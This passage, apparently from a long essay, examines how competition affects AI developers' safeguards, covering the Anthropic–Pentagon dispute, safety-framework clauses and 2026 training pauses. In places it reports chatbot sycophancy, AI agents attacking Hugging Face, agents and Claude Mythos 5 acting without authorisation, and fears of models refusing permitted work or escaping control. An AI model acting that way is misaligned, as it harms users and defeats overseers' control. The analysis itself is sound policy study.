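The third part is doubtful because GPT-4o's admirers were comparing GPT-5 with OpenAI's own older product. They would have missed GPT-4o even if every other company's chatbot had been as reserved as GPT-5, and some would have cancelled their subscriptions and used no chatbot at all.

Other users could have switched to a rival, but many rival models were sycophantic too. Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and others as well as OpenAI. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users, which is consistent with a fear of cancellations, but equally consistent with concern about the cost of running an extra model. Turley's message about competitive pressure came about two months later, so it can help explain the changes from October onwards but not the August decision.

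Releasing a weakened version of a safer model can still protect users more than withholding it. If a new model halves the number of harmful answers and the company then gives up a fifth of that improvement to please users, harmful answers are still 40 per cent below their original level. The danger is that the company does this several times. Each change may be as small as an extra "Great start", and none would look like removing a safeguard.

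Some safeguards don't make users like a chatbot less, so developers have little commercial reason to weaken them. In 2026 OpenAI tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT detect risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

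## Buyers and governments that want safeguards removed

Some business customers pay extra for safer models, but other buyers, including governments, may want a safeguard removed because it stops them from doing something, and may threaten to buy elsewhere. That threat is much more credible if a competitor will supply the product without the safeguard.

### Handguns that recognise their user

American gun makers faced this kind of pressure long before AI developers did. A smart gun, or personalised gun, is a handgun meant to fire only for its owner, whom it identifies by a feature such as a fingerprint or a radio signal from a watch. It could protect children who find a gun at home and police officers whose guns are grabbed in a struggle, but it would not stop owners from shooting someone deliberately.

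In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, one of the largest American handgun makers, signed an agreement with the US government and several cities to settle lawsuits against it. The company promised to spend 2 per cent of its firearms revenue on developing user-recognition technology and to build it into new designs within three years. It also accepted strict rules on how dealers could sell its guns. Under another clause, Smith & Wesson would put the technology in all its guns if the eight largest manufacturers agreed to do the same. A written condition like this would be excellent evidence for the third part of the three-part test, but the case fails the first part because Smith & Wesson had no finished smart gun.

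The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, accused Smith & Wesson of surrendering. Gun owners boycotted the company, some shops and wholesalers dropped its products, and its sales reportedly fell by about 40 per cent. No other large manufacturer signed the agreement, so customers who disliked it could buy a Ruger or a Glock. In 2001 Smith & Wesson's British owner sold it for $15 million, having paid $112 million in 1987, although the buyer also took on debt. The boycott is a poor measure of how much people disliked smart guns, because many boycotters objected mainly to the dealer rules or to any deal with the government.

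### The New Jersey law

In 2002 New Jersey passed a law that would have forced every manufacturer to follow the first to bring out a personalised handgun. About three years after a company delivered one production model to a dealer anywhere in the United States, shops in New Jersey would have been allowed to sell only personalised handguns, with a few exceptions such as guns for the police.

The law would have removed the fear of losing customers to a rival within the state, but only after some company had made the first sale. Until then, it gave opponents of the mandate a strong reason to prevent that sale.

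Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop in Maryland expects to earn $10,000 from selling a smart gun, and that 100,000 future buyers in New Jersey would each consider themselves $50 worse off if they could buy only smart guns. The shop's first delivery would cost those buyers $5 million, 500 times what the shop would earn. Without the law, the buyers could ignore the new gun.

In 2014 the German company Armatix tried to sell its iP1 pistol in the United States. The small-calibre gun fired only when a matching watch was nearby. A California gun shop that had reportedly stocked it denied any connection after an angry reaction. Andy Raymond, a Maryland dealer, announced that he would sell the pistol, but he received death threats and gave up almost at once.

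The law was probably not the only reason for the threats. Some gun owners feared similar mandates elsewhere, and others doubted that an electronic gun would work in an emergency. The NRA said it opposed mandates, not the technology. The pistol itself also raised doubts. Later in 2014, New Jersey's acting attorney general decided that the iP1 did not meet the law's definition, because anyone could fire it while the watch was close by. In 2017, a hacker showed that cheap magnets could make it fire without the watch.

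Armatix wanted to sell its pistol, but dealers kept it from customers. The dealers had much to lose, because they made their living from ordinary guns that people could easily buy at another shop. In 2019 New Jersey replaced the mandate with a rule that gun shops must stock at least one approved personalised model once such models are available. Four years later the American company Biofire began taking orders for a pistol that recognises its owner's fingerprint or face. The repeal and better sensors may each have helped bring that pistol to market.

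### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic remove limits on how the military could use Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

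In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to it and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so the demand also applied to Anthropic's competitors.

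Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. If the military used Claude for surveillance, it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. If that is right, a promise to obey the law could still permit surveillance that was once impractical because it needed too many people.

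The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, accepting the two limits would have changed little in practice, and the main disagreement was over who had the right to set them.

### A buyer with other suppliers

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised those concerns. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, and the government did not dispute it in court. It is unusually direct evidence that a buyer used competitors' willingness as leverage against an AI safeguard.

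Suppose the department values Claude at 100 without limits and 85 with the two limits, and values a rival's model at 90 without limits. It will switch to the rival even though it considers Claude the better model. If the rival insists on the same limits and the value of its model drops to 75, the department does better to accept the limits and keep Claude.

OpenAI, Anthropic's largest competitor, announced an agreement with the Pentagon soon after the department broke with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. For these limits, it relied partly on existing law and partly on keeping its models in the cloud, where it could run its own safety software. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the department's terms a few days earlier.

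Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was criticising a competitor that had just taken over his customer, and software that blocks certain requests may work better than a contract clause. But a clause that only restates the law adds little protection if the law itself is the problem. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google later supported Anthropic in court, but in a personal capacity that did not bind their employers.

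### The penalties

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

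The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could not do any with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The government later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

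Competition explains only part of what happened. Any buyer with other suppliers can cancel a contract, but only a government can order thousands of other companies to avoid a supplier. Hegseth could have threatened the same penalties even if every AI developer had insisted on the two limits, though it would have been harder to carry them out without losing access to the best models.

### Who sets limits on lawful use

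The government argued that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic had proposed that officials call it in real time when they needed an exception to one of its limits. If accurate, this is a serious objection, because a commander can't wait for a software company to respond. Michael also feared that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

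Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He said Anthropic based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. That reasoning answers much of the government's argument about autonomous weapons, since a manufacturer can reasonably refuse to sell a product for a task it can't do safely. It is less convincing on surveillance, where Anthropic objected partly to what the law allows. Most people would want Congress to settle that, although it may take years.

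Michael has since described the limits more broadly, telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The court's account of the negotiations mentions only two restrictions that Anthropic ultimately refused to drop, on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

### Two courts and two designations

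The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the penalties on 26 March while the case continued. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about security. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

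The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the government did not need to show that Anthropic had a bad motive.

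The two courts also emphasised different facts about the technology. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, that it cannot change or shut down a model after delivering it, and that the department tests each new model before using it. The majority in Washington focused on how Anthropic designs its models, noting that the company builds restrictions into Claude. It thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would make a model refuse work the contract allowed. The department's tests might catch such a refusal, but they can't cover every situation in a war.

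On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request still appeared to be pending at the start of December 2026, which left the department free to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

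### Whether this is withholding

Anthropic kept offering the Pentagon Claude with the two limits and refused to sell it without them. The Pentagon turned that offer down, so Anthropic did not withhold a safer model. If Anthropic had agreed to drop the limits, the case would have been closer to dilution.

Even that description treats the limits as a safety feature of the product, which is doubtful. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Unlike a watermark, the limits did not change the software, so they could prevent harm only if the department honored them or feared being sued for breaking them.

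An earlier episode did involve a safeguard in the product. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to make the model usable for its work. This looks more like correcting mistaken refusals than giving up protection, since a public health agency has good reasons to ask about diseases.

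The dispute could still make other developers less willing to build safeguards. In October, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The ruling may discourage technical safeguards most, because the majority relied on the restrictions built into Claude. A developer that wants military customers might not train its next model to refuse certain tasks, so there would be no finished safer version for outsiders to discover.

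The same government has also pushed Anthropic toward restraint. In June the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of the company's most capable models, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's direct loss was small for a company of its size. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most about $100 million a year, and contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1 per cent of its revenue, according to its prospectus.

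Anthropic feared much larger losses from other customers. It told the California court that if all the penalties stood, it could lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers asked about the penalties. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, and Lin blocked the penalties within a month. In November Anthropic was still claiming billions in lost business, a figure no court had confirmed, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

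Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the dispute. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, and the shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price. They were already falling the next morning when Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, so his remarks may have had little to do with the drop. The refusal may also have attracted customers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps shortly after the ban, though a download chart doesn't show how many people kept using the app or paid for it.

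Other models were apparently not perfect substitutes for Claude. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "we are very close here".

Anthropic kept the two limits even though it knew that competitors would supply the Pentagon and that Hegseth had threatened severe penalties. It loosened its scaling policy in the same month, so it was not equally firm about all its safety commitments. A developer with less income from other customers, or one that sold mainly to the military, would have found it much harder to refuse.

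## Commitments and pauses when competitors do not match them

In the same year as the Pentagon dispute, AI developers also had to decide whether to delay dangerous models while their competitors carried on. Such delays are restraint rather than withholding, but both involve a safety step that sets a developer back and that rivals may not take. Delays are much easier to study because developers usually announce them.

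A pause is still imperfect evidence of how a developer would treat a safer product. A developer may be sued if its dangerous model breaks into somebody's computers, so it has selfish reasons to wait. It runs much less risk by leaving off a watermark.

### What the written policies allow

The largest developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply to a model that has them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research centre GovAI, counted thirteen such frameworks and found that at least six took competitors' models into account.

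In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model with "High or Critical capability" without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the other developer has done this and judge that lowering its safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It also promises to announce the change, share information supporting its judgement, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

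That last promise sets a low minimum. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95 per cent of requests for help with a weapon and a rival's stopped 60 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 61 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. Only OpenAI's own judgement about the overall risk would prevent this.

Anthropic's clause grew broader. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this one contained no promise to stay safer than the rival.

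In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0. According to The Next Web, the new version leaves out Anthropic's 2023 promise to train a model only once it had sufficient safeguards ready, and commits the company only to matching competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company did not feel it made sense to make "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead". This was unusually frank, as Williams and colleagues had found no framework in which a developer openly gave competitive disadvantage as a reason for relaxing safeguards. However, Kaplan was explaining why Anthropic gave up a promise about future models, not why it left out a finished safeguard.

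In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September but kept a milder statement that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. It may also accept weaker security for a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

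Meta's 2025 framework defines a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If a competitor's model could do the same damage, Meta's model may never reach the threshold, so Meta would not need to decide to lower any safeguard. Microsoft and Amazon count only the help a model gives beyond existing tools, which for Microsoft include open-weight models.

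Google's February sentence comes closest to satisfying the third part of the three-part test, because it made Google's safeguards conditional on what its rivals did. But the sentence was about safeguards in general, not a safer model that was ready to release. Williams and colleagues describe no case in which a company had used its clause.

### If a rival's model is already dangerous

OpenAI and Anthropic defend their clauses by arguing from marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If a terrorist can get help from a competitor's model, a filter on ChatGPT will not stop him, and OpenAI would be paying for a filter that protects nobody.

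For weapons and hacking, this argument works only if an attacker knows about the competitor's model and can easily switch to it. Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon, and 30 of them would try only ChatGPT because it is the chatbot they know. If OpenAI removes its filter, those 30 can get help they would not have found elsewhere. Two unfiltered models may also be more useful together than either alone, since one may be good at chemistry and the other at writing code.

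The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, it harms the people who use it, whatever other chatbots do. Suppose a chatbot without safeguards seriously harms 1 user in 100,000. A rival with 50 million users would harm 500 people, and a developer with 200 million users that copied the rival would harm another 2,000. Williams and colleagues make the same point about suicide and psychosis, which they expect to increase with the number of people exposed.

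The risk of losing control of a model may also add up across companies. If two models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2 per cent. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

A developer may also misjudge its rival. It has to work out how capable the rival's model is, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and how much the total danger would rise if it relaxed its own. Developers struggle to assess the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having established that the model needed them. Rivals may exaggerate their models' abilities in public and keep some safeguards secret, which would make them look more reckless than they are. A developer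 that wants to save money has little reason to correct this impression.

Even if each developer correctly judges that its own contribution to the risk is small, the total could be large. If six developers each raise the danger by 5 per cent, and the increases compound, the danger ends up about 34 per cent higher. Williams and colleagues also point out that this reasoning would sound strange in aviation, where no regulator would let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

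They also mention a legal risk. A developer that recognises a hazard, adds a safeguard and later weakens it because of a competitor can hardly tell a court that the harm was unforeseeable. Some courts also hold several companies liable for the same injury when any of them could have caused it alone, as in asbestos cases.

Developers could also use the marginal-risk argument to defend withholding a safer product. The argument is fairly strong for text watermarks, given Willison's point that cheats can switch to another chatbot. It is very weak for sycophancy, because a developer that makes its chatbot less flattering protects its own users even if every other chatbot continues to flatter. Competitors' behaviour therefore gives the developer a commercial reason to keep the flattery, but not a safety reason.

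### Mythos and the summer pauses

In early 2026 Anthropic had a model called Mythos that it considered too dangerous for the public. In June it released Fable, the same model with safeguards, because it had decided that the version without them posed too great a risk of cyberattacks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic therefore offered the public the safer of its two versions, whereas Liggett withheld its safer cigarette.

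Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). This is his own estimate, and he had an interest in making the sacrifice sound large. There is no sign that Anthropic waited for a rival to promise the same. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both offering some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), though OpenAI may have had its own reasons.

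Anthropic was less willing to stop training new models alone. On 4 June it published a report about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. The company called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause temporarily, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. It argued that less careful companies would otherwise overtake it. The forum essay *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that this overlooks many other possible effects of a lone pause. For example, a pause by one leading company might make it easier for a government to demand that the others pause too.

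OpenAI announced a pause in training before Anthropic did. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI found that its upcoming model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. On 18 August it said it was pausing some model work. Kahn (2026) describes a two-week break in training and new security controls. Days before the announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

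OpenAI took the safer course even though its closest competitor had just publicly declined to slow down. This is good evidence that a developer can take a costly safety step alone, but the circumstances were exceptional. The attack on Hugging Face was recent, so *L*, the loss a developer avoids by taking the safer course, was probably very large.

About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, attributes the pause to two incidents reported in late July, one involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their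 old jobs.

Anthropic announced its pause after OpenAI did, but the order of the announcements is weak evidence that one company's pause caused the other's. If Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and was over by the end of August, it may well have begun before OpenAI announced anything. Both companies also had incidents of their own to deal with.

### The evaluator pledge and who matched it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety was not enough by itself. He proposed three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, who are independent experts with access similar to an employee's. Industry and democratic governments would then govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek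 coordination with China.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second step required other companies and governments to take part, partly because competition law makes a private agreement to slow down risky. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the essay within hours. Their agreement did not bind them to anything, but OpenAI also matched Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Later in September, the White House and several AI companies signed an accord that, according to Amodei, recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

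This is the clearest case in 2026 of a rival following a voluntary safety step. It was also a relatively easy step to follow. Evaluators take up employees' time and may see trade secrets, but a developer that admits them doesn't have to delay a model or make its chatbot less pleasant to use, and it is unlikely to lose customers over having evaluators on site.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the pledges excellent but thinks that neither company has fully kept its promise. He believes both companies do useful things with the evaluators but do not give them the access an employee would have, in order to protect their intellectual property.

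One outside review also published limited results. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could see that evidence, but other outsiders have to trust its judgement.

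Amodei (2026) thinks that rivals follow good examples partly because companies compete for employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says that after a few such conversations those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company may copy a rival's safety practice even if its own customers don't care about it. Mowshowitz likes this idea but worries that some candidates name the practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead rivals about what applicants want.

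### OpenAI's second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In the last full week of September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. It had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. Beaumont reported that OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September, after its own researchers raised security concerns, OpenAI said it would also delay GPT-6.1 Astra.

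The company again acted without a matching promise from its rivals, and this time they kept releasing new models. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Anthropic and Google may have considered their own models safe enough to release, and so had no reason to delay. Still, the events show that OpenAI could not count on others to slow down with it, and that it was prepared to hold back a new version of its leading model anyway, at least after a series of embarrassing incidents. There is too little public information to say how many customers OpenAI lost.

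A delayed model may also contain improvements that would benefit users. For example, a new model may be better at both hacking and recognising that a user is suicidal. If a developer holds it back because of the hacking, its users miss the second improvement. This is still restraint, because the developer considers the new model more dangerous overall, but the effect on a user in distress may be much the same as withholding a safer model.

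### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

At the end of November Anthropic announced three steps. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It put off the general release of new advanced models until it could better detect and prevent misuse. It also barred staff from using a newly trained model that advances the state of the art to improve its successors during the first 14 days.

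Reports differ on how many models the second step covers. Scripps News describes a pause on the general release of new advanced models, while Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* mentions only "some" of them. In either case, older models stayed on sale, and neither report suggests that Anthropic withdrew the models it had released earlier in November.

Anthropic is using the delay to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. It has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others. Its most sensitive models must now run on separate computers with strictly limited access, and staff are reviewing the training data, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic says it will wait longer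 if it isn't satisfied in January, and it is continuing smaller research projects in the meantime.

The 14-day rule is meant to give people time to study a new model before it is used to build the next one. Safety and security research is exempt once Anthropic approves the model for internal use. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days after a large advance. Anthropic's last two launches before the announcement, on 22 September and 9 November, were 48 days apart. If both had counted as large advances, a 60-day wait would have lasted longer than that gap, while a 14-day wait would have covered less than a third of it.

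Anthropic took all three steps before it knew whether anyone would follow. On the same day, OpenAI published a statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other leading developers to commit to the same. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI set no threshold, date or means of enforcement. OpenAI's statement is not equivalent to Anthropic's steps, because a company can agree to it without changing its near-term plans. Other companies had only a day or two to respond by the start of December, so it would be unfair to conclude much yet.

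Anthropic's decision is hard to reconcile with the plans in its own prospectus. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own, but will slow development further only if the whole industry does. Perhaps Anthropic is willing to accept a delay of some weeks alone, but not one long enough to lose its competitive position. Amodei still calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

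### What a delay costs

Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay. He says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in six weeks if its rivals continued at full speed. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, as METR's estimate suggests, six weeks of progress now equals up to twelve weeks at the old pace, though Anthropic loses less than that because smaller-scale research continues.

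Anthropic told investors about the delay before it told the public. In its prospectus of 26 October, as Tech Trenches notes, it wrote that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. It also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. This is useful evidence on the third part of the three-part test, because Anthropic chose to delay despite the competitive risk it described to shareholders.

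The cost in money is harder to estimate. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is available, which it expects in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Six weeks at that rate come to about $4.3 billion. This is a poor estimate of the cost of the delay, because Anthropic can still use the computers to answer customers' questions or for its other research. Anthropic loses whatever the next model would have earned during the six-week delay, plus any customers who choose a rival's model in the meantime. Amodei refers to "costly delays" in his essay, but the reports on it give no figure.

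Rushing also has risks. In the same prospectus, Anthropic says its models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which would make accidents and government intervention more likely. It also warns that a serious accident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A developer that paused alone would still face this second risk.

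Anthropic's share price is not much help in estimating the cost of the delay. The shares opened about 7 per cent higher on the day of the announcement and closed up 15.9 per cent, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise may not mean that investors saw the delay as a benefit, because the prospectus had already disclosed most of it. A widely used share index was also adding the company that day, so funds that copy the index had to buy the shares. Still, the rise is some evidence that investors were not alarmed.

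### Publicity, advantage or necessity

Tech Trenches, a critical blog, argues that the pause in training is mainly publicity. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blog also lists Anthropic warnings that came around the time of a product launch or a step towards selling shares. Fudan University noted similar timing for the June report, which appeared days after Anthropic reportedly filed confidentially for its listing.

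The argument from timing is weak, because Anthropic launched so many products and took so many steps towards its listing in 2026 that almost any date would have been near one of them. The point about verification is better. A rival that can't check whether a pause is real has less reason to copy it, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that secrecy makes it harder for firms to slow down together. But the prospectus makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay, since a company can be punished for false statements to investors. Tech Trenches accepts this and believes Anthropic did move something. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates if Anthropic let them see the plans and publish their findings.

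Other critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that keep competitors out. Trent calls its slowdown a moat. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, as saying that the leading companies could afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules. A company that has just raised $81 billion could certainly afford an evaluator and a compulsory wait more easily than a smaller one trying to catch up.

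Amodei's proposals partly answer this objection. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most small developers. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he wants AI companies to stay liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have followed every rule. A company looking only for protection would be unlikely to ask for either. But a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting to Congress in October would have overridden some state rules and let the government ask a court to stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk of enormous damage or many casualties. Two days after the full text became public, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the part about state laws. The essay's proposals may reflect a real change of mind or a response to that criticism.

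A third group of critics thinks the companies slowed down only because they had to. That is plausible for the summer pauses and for GPT-6.1 Astra, which all followed incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions. Anthropic denies that any incident caused its November decision. In the days before the announcement, there were rumours that the company had used AI to find a way of breaking encryption (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic has not confirmed them, and some experts consider them overblown. The rumours are unlikely to have caused the delay in training, which Anthropic had already disclosed in October. The summer's incidents may still have influenced the November decision, even if no new incident triggered it.

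Many safety advocates think the steps are much too small. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety said in November that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory, and more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement rather than a two-week wait. Amodei agrees that voluntary steps are insufficient, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

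In January, when Anthropic will know much more about what its rivals have done, it will have to decide whether to extend the delay. If it waits longer while Google and OpenAI train new models, the delay will be harder to dismiss as publicity. If it starts on time, outsiders will have difficulty telling whether it did so because its security had improved enough or because its competitors had come too close.

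## Conditions that decide whether a safer product is released and copied

In autumn 2026 Anthropic delayed a model without knowing whether anyone would follow, while OpenAI left its text watermark off for most of the world even though a large rival had already turned its own on. The safeguards themselves and who bears their burden partly explain the difference. Older industries offer a useful comparison because their safer products have had decades to spread or disappear.

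### Air bags and a rule that kept moving

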